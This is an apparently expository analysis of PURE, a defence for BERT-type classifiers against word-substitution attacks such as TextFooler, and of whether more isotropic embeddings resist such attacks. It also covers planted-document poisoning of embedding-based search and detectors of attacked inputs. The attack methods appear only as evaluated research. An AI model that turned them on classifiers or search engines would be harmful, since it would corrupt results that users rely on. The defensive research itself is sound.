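Wang and colleagues also say that PURE makes the embeddings more isotropic. They estimate anisotropy at 0.129 for ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 0.008 after PURE is applied. But this estimate is an average, and it would also be near zero if the embeddings of positive reviews all pointed one way and those of negative reviews the opposite way, even though nearly all the variance would then lie along one line.

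### Results for BERT

The three attacks query the classifier repeatedly and use its scores to choose their changes. TextFooler ranks words by how much the classifier relies on them and replaces the most important ones with similar words. PWWS also substitutes words, and TextBugger can both substitute words and make small spelling changes. Each pair of figures in the table gives BERT-base's percentage accuracy, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then with PURE.

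| Dataset | Task | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Best other defence, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film review sentiment | 92.1, 90.9 | 6.3, 30.4 | 30.4, 47.2 | 13.8, 36.0 | 18.1 |
| MR | Film review sentiment | 85.6, 85.6 | 5.4, 25.9 | 24.9, 40.1 | 13.2, 31.6 | 15.4 |
| CR | Product review sentiment | 92.3, 88.8 | 4.0, 37.2 | 36.7, 58.0 | 10.6, 33.5 | 15.2 |
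| SUBJ | Subjective or objective | 97.4, 96.8 | 25.3, 67.9 | 63.2, 80.1 | 42.0, 73.8 | 50.3 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase or not | 84.4, 82.2 | 2.3, 17.2 | 3.3, 16.3 | 4.4, 18.6 | 22.0 |
| SICK | Entailment | 86.9, 84.3 | 20.8, 38.7 | 26.4, 38.5 | 25.1, 39.6 | 37.2 |

On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rises from 6.32% to 30.37%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews falls from 92.09% to 90.88%. The attack still succeeds on most reviews, but the average number of queries it needs rises from 87 to 134.

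Wang and colleagues compared PURE with nine other defences. Some train the model on deliberately perturbed embeddings, some average predictions over random synonym substitutions, some change the loss function, and one adds noise inside the network. PURE had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, but its lead was sometimes tiny. On the CR dataset under the TextBugger attack, it beat the next-best defence by 0.8 percentage points, or three of 376 reviews.

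Ordinary BERT trained on SST-2 with up to four adversarial versions of each review still lost a larger share of its accuracy under attack than PURE did.

The benefit was smaller on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 3.7% to 11.6% on one dataset and from 3.3% to 7.6% on another, while accuracy on unaltered questions fell by one to two points.

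PURE also helped when a model was tested on reviews from a dataset it hadn't trained on. Models using PURE lost the smallest average share of their accuracy under attack in two of four such tests, and the second smallest in the other two, behind SAFER, a defence based on random synonyms. But PURE reduced accuracy on unaltered text more in one case, where a model trained on product reviews and tested on SST-2 scored 77.7% with PURE and 84.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

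### Other encoders and decoders

Wang and colleagues repeated the SST-2 test with 12 more models. They argue that PURE works better on models trained to fill in masked words, and that its weak effect on Qwen2.5 reflects the difference between encoders and decoders in the 2021 data. The next table orders the models by how much PURE raised their accuracy under TextFooler. It includes the later encoder DeBERTa and two encoders, BGE and GIST, trained to produce embeddings that can be compared.

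| Model | Type | No attack | TextFooler | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | Encoder | 96.5, 95.0 | 9.9, 37.8 | 27.9 |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 92.1, 90.9 | 6.3, 30.4 | 24.1 |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 93.1, 91.7 | 8.8, 29.9 | 21.0 |
| BGE-large | Encoder | 94.1, 91.9 | 10.3, 30.8 | 20.5 |
| GIST-base | Encoder | 92.9, 89.0 | 5.8, 24.2 | 18.4 |
| GIST-large | Encoder | 94.5, 92.1 | 8.4, 25.5 | 17.1 |
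| OPT-350M | Decoder | 93.3, 90.3 | 4.7, 16.3 | 11.6 |
| BGE-base | Encoder | 93.0, 89.4 | 7.7, 19.1 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 94.8, 93.0 | 5.9, 16.1 | 10.3 |
| OPT-125M | Decoder | 92.5, 86.4 | 4.6, 13.7 | 9.1 |
| DeBERTa-base | Encoder | 95.5, 94.2 | 13.0, 21.3 | 8.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 95.2, 94.7 | 10.4, 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Decoder | 93.5, 91.4 | 5.7, 9.1 | 3.4 |

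The six largest gains are all in encoders, but the two OPT decoders gain about as much as RoBERTa-base and more than RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-base. OPT-125M also loses six points of ordinary accuracy. The gains for the two sizes of DeBERTa, 8.4 and 27.9 points, differ by more than the average gains for encoders and decoders do. Qwen2.5 is the outlier, and one model is not enough evidence that decoders as a group respond differently.

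Model size doesn't explain Qwen2.5's result either. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread adversarial changes over several components, but this Qwen model has 494 million parameters, only slightly more than DeBERTa-large, which gained the most.

BGE and GIST also fit the dominance explanation poorly. Encoders trained this way usually have no dimension with a large share of the variance, so a defence that works by removing such a dimension should help them less. But three of these four models gained 17 points or more.

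### Removing several components from Qwen2.5

To follow up on Qwen2.5's weak result, Wang and colleagues removed more than one component per review. These are the results on SST-2:

| Components removed | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.47% | 5.66% | 34.71% | 16.91% |
| One | 91.43% | 9.06% | 34.27% | 16.91% |
| Three | 91.16% | 13.18% | 39.81% | 21.86% |
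| Five | 87.64% | 13.73% | 39.32% | 23.56% |

For Qwen2.5, removing one component raised accuracy only under TextFooler. Removing three raised it under all three attacks, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by almost the same amount as with one removed. Removing five lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by another 3.5 points and gave little further protection. Accuracy under TextFooler rose by a further 0.55 points, or about ten of 1,821 reviews. Even then, Qwen2.5 stayed well below the 30.37% that BERT reached with one component removed.

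Wang and colleagues conclude that this confirms the contrast they drew from Timkey and van Schijndel. The experiment doesn't test that contrast, because they did not measure cosine contributions in Qwen2.5. The 2021 figures describe stored dimensions and random tokens, usually from different texts. PURE removes directions that it calculates separately for each text, so they can differ between texts.

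A defence may need to remove only one component even when a model has several dominant dimensions. The three large dimensions in GPT-2's second-to-last layer probably form one direction, so removing a single component would deal with all three. In the last layer, where PURE operates, one dimension accounts for most of GPT-2's cosine similarity.

For encoders, the comparison is based on accuracy on unaltered text rather than accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues write that this accuracy dropped markedly when they removed more components from BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but they give no figures and do not say what happened under attack. Qwen2.5 also became less accurate on unaltered text with five components removed, so the encoders may have shown the same trade-off, with better accuracy under attack and worse accuracy without one. A table for BERT like the one above would settle this.

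What the experiment does show is narrower. For one small decoder on one dataset, removing three directions per text protects better than removing one.

### Component removal and pooling

PURE makes two changes, so Wang and colleagues also tested each one alone in BERT-base. They compared exact and randomised decomposition as well. This table shows the results against the TextFooler attack.

| Version | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, attack | MRPC, no attack | MRPC, attack |
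|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 84.40% | 2.32% |
| Component removal only | 91.71% | 10.27% | 84.12% | 7.83% |
| Weighted pooling only | 91.98% | 16.09% | 83.48% | 12.35% |
| Both, exact decomposition | 90.88% | 24.49% | 75.77% | 3.86% |
| Both, randomised decomposition | 90.88% | 30.37% | 82.20% | 17.22% |

For the last version on SST-2, the paper gives an accuracy without attack of 90.88% in some places and 91.76% in another.

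Removing the top direction is the weaker part of the defence on both datasets. On SST-2 it adds about 4 points to accuracy under attack, while weighted pooling adds nearly 10. Wang and colleagues write that each part alone significantly surpasses the baselines, but removal alone reaches only 10.27% on SST-2, lower than six of the nine other defences.

On SST-2, the combination gains 24 points, much more than the separate gains' total of 14. On MRPC, it gains 14.9 points, slightly less than their total of 15.5.

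It isn't obvious how the pooling helps. Its weights depend on how much tokens differ from the average, but in the trained model the tokens of a text are very similar by this stage. A token with a correlation of 0.8 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one with a correlation of 1, so the result should be close to an ordinary average. Like the removal, the pooling may matter mainly because it changes what the model learns during fine-tuning.

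The size of the benefit also depends heavily on α. Accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 17.5% with α at 0.5, 23.3% at 1, 30.4% at 1.5, 20.5% at 2 and 18.7% at 2.5. The figures for the chosen setting, 1.5, are identical to the headline test-set results, so the researchers appear to have chosen α using the same reviews they used to evaluate the defence. The 30.4% is the best TextFooler result of seven settings and probably overstates what a new user would get. Some of the differences between settings could also be chance variation between training runs, since the tables give only one figure per setting.

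### Randomness as an alternative explanation

PURE uses random vectors, so it can give slightly different scores for the same text each time. This variation could protect a classifier from attacks that rely on its scores, even if the direction PURE removes is irrelevant.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built a defence on this idea alone. Their method, AdvFooler, adds random noise to the embeddings at every layer when the model is in use, and needs no training. An attacker estimates a word's importance as

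I = f(x) − f(x̃)

where f is the classifier's score for the correct answer, x is the original text and x̃ is the text with that word deleted or masked. Hoang and colleagues show that with small noise in a hidden layer, I becomes a random quantity centred on its true value. Its variance grows with the noise and with how sensitive the score is to that layer.

Suppose that deleting one word lowers the score by 0.30, deleting another lowers it by 0.25, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who tests each deletion once will rank the two words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. These errors accumulate over a search of a hundred queries.

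Other defences apply randomness to the text itself. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) classifies random samples of the input, which gives attackers unreliable feedback. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) reports that random changes returned attacked models to their original accuracy, within statistical error, for six kinds of attack. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) suggests that randomness can also help because an adversarial text usually lies just across the boundary between two answers, so a random shift may move it back.

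In Wang and colleagues' tests, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 by 5.2 points, from 6.32% to 11.56%. Replacing PURE's exact decomposition with the randomised one added 5.9 points. Even if randomness caused the whole difference between the two versions, it would account for only about a quarter of PURE's gain under TextFooler and PWWS, and 15% under TextBugger, so most of the protection on SST-2 remains without it.

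On MRPC, the randomised decomposition seems to matter far more. Under TextFooler, the exact version gained only 1.5 points, while the randomised version gained 14.9. But the exact version also scored 6.4 points lower on unaltered text, so it must have learned the task less well. Noisy feedback to attackers therefore can't fully explain the randomised version's advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness also acts as a form of regularisation, which would improve training.

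The MRPC comparison is also uncertain because the paper's results for the exact version are inconsistent. A separate table lists how much each method reduced the share of accuracy lost under attack, averaged over the three attacks. It gives 13.7 points for the exact version and 17.2 for the randomised one. The accuracies in the ablation imply only about 2.8 points for the exact version. If the separate table is right, the two decompositions perform much more alike than the ablation suggests.

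Increasing r, the number of random vectors, makes the decomposition more accurate and so less random. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% with 8 vectors to 27.8% with 16 and 25.7% with 32, approaching the exact version's 24.5%. This trend is consistent with randomness helping, but the whole range is smaller than the 10-point drop when α changes from 1.5 to 2, so chance variation between training runs could produce it.

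The decomposition may not be random enough to confuse an attacker. PyTorch's function refines its random sample twice by default, so a direction's weight in the sample scales with roughly the fifth power of its strength. With 8 vectors, most of the error comes from the ninth-strongest direction and those below it. If the ninth were a third as strong as the first, it would have about 1/243 of the first's weight. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) notes more generally that this kind of randomness should not obscure the dominant structure of a matrix that is close to low rank. The noise is therefore large only for texts with many directions of similar strength, and those texts have no dominant direction to remove.

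If the experiments used PyTorch's default refinement, the advantage of the randomised version probably comes from training or chance. One could test this by training with random vectors, then fixing the random seed during the attack so that the same text always gets the same score. If accuracy under attack stayed near 30%, the advantage could not come from confusing the attacker.

### Stronger attacks and larger models

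Noise would offer little protection against an attacker who can make more queries. In the two-word example, averaging 16 queries per deletion would cut the chance of ranking the words wrongly from 24% to about 0.2%.

An attacker who knows about PURE could also look for changes that survive the removal. Wang and colleagues describe one such attack, limited to changes at right angles to the removed directions. They expect it to be much harder to carry out, but did not test it. The three attacks they did test come from a software library whose methods date from before 2021, and none of them adapts to the defence.

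All 13 models have fewer than a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains extend to models with 7 billion or more, which researchers usually fine-tune by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. This way of training could matter a great deal for PURE, because its protection seems to depend on the network reorganising its last-layer embeddings around the module. PURE also requires fine-tuning the model with the module in place, so people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

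## Whether a more even embedding space is more robust

PURE is based on a hypothesis that Wang and colleagues share with other researchers, that a more isotropic embedding space should be less sensitive to adversarial changes. The reasoning is that if a few directions carry most of the variation between embeddings, a small edit that acts along one of them can move an embedding a long way. Spreading the variation over more directions should reduce that movement.

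### The argument and its hidden premise

For small changes, we can treat a model as a linear map that stretches some input directions more than others. Suppose inputs vary equally in 768 directions. An embedding direction then has high variance when the model stretches inputs strongly towards it. If one embedding direction has all the variance, T, an input change of size 1 can move the embedding by up to √T. If 768 directions share the variance equally, the limit is √(T/768), about 28 times smaller.

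However, a more even embedding space reduces only the largest distance that an input change of size 1 can move an embedding. The average squared distance, over all such changes, stays the same. Even variance therefore helps only if attacks push embeddings along the dominant directions and movement in those directions is what changes the model's answer.

An edit can move an embedding a long way without changing the classifier's answer. Suppose two classes lie 20 apart along a dominant direction and 1 apart along a quiet one, with the boundary halfway between them. An edit can move an embedding by 3 along the dominant direction or by 0.8 along the quiet one. It would fool a classifier that relies on the quiet direction, where the boundary is only 0.5 away, but not one that relies on the dominant direction, where the boundary is 10 away. Shrinking the dominant direction tenfold wouldn't make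 a classifier safer, because it would shrink the gap between the classes and the effect of the edit by the same factor.

Some theorists argue that spreading variance evenly across components makes a model more fragile. According to *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), such a flat spectrum lets a network represent more but also lets similar inputs produce very different responses. Responses are smoother when variance falls quickly from one component to the next. In a 768-component space, the last 668 components hold 28% of the variance if it falls as 1/n, where n is the component's rank, but only 0.5% if it falls as 1/n². *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) used whitening and a training penalty to study how this decay affects robustness.

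The two arguments are compatible because one concerns the strongest directions and the other concerns the many weak ones. Whitening shrinks the strong directions and enlarges the weak ones, so one change could improve robustness while the other reduces it.

Researchers can test the premise by measuring which directions an attack moves embeddings along and checking whether deleting those directions restores the correct answer. A stronger test would be to change how even the embeddings are during training, then attack the model again.

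### Where attacks move embeddings

High-magnitude dimensions can strongly influence a model. *Embracing Anisotropy* reports that steering only a few of them can change behaviour more than steering all dimensions. But steering changes the embedding directly, while someone who can only edit text is limited to the changes in the embedding that those edits produce.

*Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT's embeddings of film reviews before and after an attack. The researchers computed the principal components of the unaltered embeddings, kept only the top few, and projected the attacked embeddings onto them. Accuracy under attack improved, and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed high.

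Deleting all but those top components changed the classifier's answers, so the attacks must have worked at least partly through low-variance directions. Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that unaltered texts and adversarial changes occupy nearly separate sets of directions. They infer this indirectly from the finding that attacked embeddings spread over more directions than either the unaltered embeddings or the changes do.

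They then built a defence that learns a small set of directions to keep. A penalty makes the kept and discarded parts statistically independent, and adversarial training exposes the model to deliberately perturbed inputs. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Version | IMDB film reviews | AG News topics | SST-2 film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
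| Adversarial training only | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| Learned directions and penalty, no adversarial training | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Learned directions and adversarial training, no penalty | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Everything | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |

The SST-2 figure for the full defence is 46.3% elsewhere in the paper, probably because of transposed digits.

Zheng and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the projection, but the independence penalty seems to matter at least as much. Without the penalty, adding projection to adversarial training raises accuracy by only 4 to 7 points on two datasets and lowers it by 3 points on SST-2.

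A defence by Zheng and colleagues that keeps the strongest directions works about as well on SST-2 as PURE, which removes the strongest one. "Strongest" has a different meaning in each method, because PURE compares the tokens within one text and Zheng and colleagues compare whole texts. Even so, it is hard to explain why both work if attacks mainly exploit dominant directions.

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, suggest that attacks affect both the top and middle components of an embedding. An attack has to change the top components to succeed, because they hold most of the information useful to a classifier. It also leaves a residue in the middle components, because the altered text is unusual. On many tasks, a simple linear detector of this residue outperformed earlier detectors. The detector worked poorly for images, which an attacker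 can change far more gradually than words.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the top principal components of the input data contributed very little to adversarial changes, while individual components in the middle contributed the most. Because this result is about the input data, it doesn't show which components of an embedding the changes affect.

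*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured embeddings directly in vision-language models, which represent images and text in a common form. In one version of the model CLIP, attacked images had more energy than normal images in the directions with the least variance. The top ten components of normal images also reconstructed attacked images less accurately than normal ones. However, the distributions of normal and attacked images differed most along the top 20 components. The premise is therefore partly right, at least for this model. Attacks shift embeddings along dominant directions, but they also push them into directions that ordinary inputs rarely use.

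GeoDetect uses this second effect to identify attacks by measuring how unusual an embedding's position is. Uneven variance can make attacks easier to detect. A move of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, which is easy to notice. If every direction had a standard deviation of 1, the same move would be one standard deviation and would look ordinary.

The method worked very well when attacks targeted the image embedding. Its AUC for that version of CLIP was at least 96.6% on five image-classification datasets. AUC is the chance that a random attacked image scores as more unusual than a random normal one. The method was much less reliable when attacks targeted the combined image-and-text embedding of another model, TCL. In image search with TCL, the score based on nearest neighbours had an AUC of about 33%, so attacked images usually scored as less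 unusual than normal ones.

Attackers who took the detector into account also weakened it. In image search on the Flickr30k dataset, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour score for CLIP fell from 99.99% to 67.8%. The AUC of a score based on local dimensionality was 84% to 95% on the COCO dataset but fell as low as 32% on Flickr30k. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as robust under these conditions, which fits the COCO results much better than the Flickr30k ones.

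Their theory also has a gap, so the measurements are better evidence than the derivation. The theory is meant to explain why attacked inputs move away from the average, but it predicts that an attack multiplies each component by λ/(σ + λ), where σ is the component's variance and λ is a positive constant. This factor is always below 1, so every component shrinks, and attacked inputs would move closer to the average if the embeddings are centred.

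### Reworded queries and planted documents

Search engines that rank documents by embedding similarity provide a more direct test, because they have no classifier that could adapt to a change in scale. An attacker can plant documents designed to appear in the results for particular queries.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested nine search models and found that they differed widely in how easily planted documents reached the top results. Among models that use cosine similarity, E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, and its embeddings of random texts were also much more similar to one another. The paper proposes that a narrower embedding space is easier to attack because an attacker needs fewer documents to cover its queries, but it does not establish that narrowness causes the vulnerability.

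If a planted document points along the average query, its mean cosine with the queries is the square root of the queries' mean cosine with each other. The document's mean cosine is therefore 0.86 in a narrow space where the queries' is 0.74, but only 0.25 in a more even space where theirs is 0.061. However, ordinary documents also have higher cosines in the narrow space, so the planted document won't necessarily outrank them.

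Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared eight models, six of them built on large language models. They misspelled, reordered and paraphrased queries, swapped in synonyms and removed common words. They also planted up to 50 documents in collections of millions. They then correlated the resulting damage with the mean cosine similarity between document embeddings for every model except Contriever, whose scoring method rewards long vectors regardless of direction.

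Models with a higher mean cosine were generally more fragile. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for synonyms, 0.92 for word order and 0.91 for both misspellings and planted documents. For misspellings and synonyms, it was also high on a second dataset, NQ, and somewhat lower on a third, HotpotQA. Fragility to paraphrasing was clearly linked to mean cosine only on HotpotQA.

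IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, had no consistent relationship with robustness. For planted documents, its correlations with attack success were 0.65, 0.62 and 0.14. All three were positive, meaning that models with more even embeddings tended to be easier to attack, but none was statistically significant.

With only seven models, even a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.99. The result for planted documents on MS MARCO also depends on a difference between two groups of models. With 50 planted documents, attacks succeeded for 6% to 10% of queries in BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and for less than 1% in the other four models. Those three models also handled misspellings worse than the general-purpose language-model retrievers. DIVER and ReasonEmbed were specially trained for queries that require reasoning, which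 could have affected both their geometry and their robustness.

Li and colleagues therefore tried changing the geometry itself by further training a small Qwen3 search model with a penalty on the cosine between documents. Its mean cosine on a financial dataset fell from 0.801 to 0.139, and its search quality on that dataset stayed the same. But the model did not become consistently better at handling altered queries. They don't report whether it became harder to attack with planted documents.

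One possible reason is that the penalty mostly removed a component shared by all documents. Such a component can raise every cosine without changing the ranking. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* similarly found that penalizing mean cosine in BERT and two related encoders mainly shifted the average embedding, especially in one dimension, and left the variance very uneven. If that explanation is right, mean cosine could be a useful warning sign of fragility without causing it.

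Li and colleagues also tested whether attention direction matters. GTE, a language-model retriever with attention in both directions, was the only model in which no planted document succeeded. Giving the small Qwen3 model the same kind of attention did not consistently improve it, although it may have needed much more retraining to benefit.

Evenly spread embeddings show no clearer advantage in defending against planted documents. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested filters that inspect documents as they enter a collection. They used groups of planted documents that looked unremarkable individually, and rebuilt the filters for each of five encoders.

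| Encoder | Mean cosine of queries | Top ten results still captured after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.061 | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.364 | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.416 | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 0.719 | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.740 | 9.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.06. GTE-large and E5-large have almost the same mean cosine but the lowest and highest numbers of captured results. Five encoders are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but evenly spread embeddings clearly didn't solve the problem.

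This comparison appears to represent the planted documents as vectors instead of text. If so, it tests how well filters can distinguish positions in the embedding space, not how easily someone can write a text whose embedding lands at a chosen position. MiniLM could still be harder to attack with real text, as *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found.

Pathak and Sharma detected more attacks when they used information beyond the geometry of the embeddings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best filter on incoming documents caught 4.2% of attacks. A detector that also used how recent each document was and how many different queries retrieved it caught all of them, although an attacker could try to imitate normal demand.

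### Why uneven embeddings can suit classifiers

Even variance could also make a model worse at its ordinary task. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with the loss

loss = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

A positive λ makes the embeddings more even. Making them less even, with a negative λ, beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and some of it could be luck, because the researchers chose the best of several settings for the penalty. The more persuasive evidence is that making the embeddings more even lowered performance in nearly every combination.

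These results concern accuracy on ordinary text, and all three models are encoders. Rudman and Eickhoff also note that fine-tuning gives a model little time to reorganise its embeddings, so training it from the start to have even embeddings might work better.

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) offer an explanation in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. A linear classifier works best when the embeddings of each class form a tight cluster, far from the other classes. In the extreme case, each class collapses to a single point. With two classes, the points lie on one line, so the IsoScore is 0. With 14 classes, the points vary along at most 13 dimensions, so the IsoScore of 768-dimensional embeddings can't exceed 0.016.

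An embedding space can be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters, so their conclusion that it can't is too strong. In 768 dimensions, 769 equally large clusters can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions. The variance is then the same in every direction, however tight each cluster is. Isotropy and clustering conflict seriously only when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, but that is true of most text classifiers.

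To test the idea, Mickus and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly to improve classification on four datasets. As the clusters became clearer, IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. These correlations come from successive steps of the same training process, where any two steadily changing quantities would correlate strongly, so the direction of the change is more informative than the size of the correlations.

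Tight, widely separated clusters should also be harder to attack, because an edit has to move an embedding further to change its class. An uneven space could therefore be more robust if its dominant direction separates the classes. Similarity search has different needs because it must rank many texts by how similar they are instead of sorting them into a few groups. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task.

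### Tolerance to low-precision arithmetic

"Robustness" can also mean that a model still works when its numbers are stored less precisely to save memory and computation. Large activations are known to make this harder, but this problem is separate from adversarial attacks.

A common 8-bit format rounds each value to one of 255 evenly spaced levels, from −127 to 127 times some step size. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is 100 and the other 767 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The step must then be about 0.79 to include the 100, so nearly a third of the other values round to zero. Without the large coordinate, the step could be about 0.03.

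Rotating the axes can fix this without making the space more even. If the rotation spreads the large value equally over all 768 coordinates, it adds only about 3.6 to the size of each, and a step of about 0.05 is enough.

An isotropic space can still be hard to store precisely. A coordinate that averages 100 but varies no more than the others doesn't lower IsoScore, yet it uses up most of the available range. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* mentions better tolerance of low precision as a theoretical benefit of isotropy, but that benefit also depends on the average embedding and the choice of axes. Training a model without extreme outliers can therefore make it easier to compress without making it more robust to misleading inputs.
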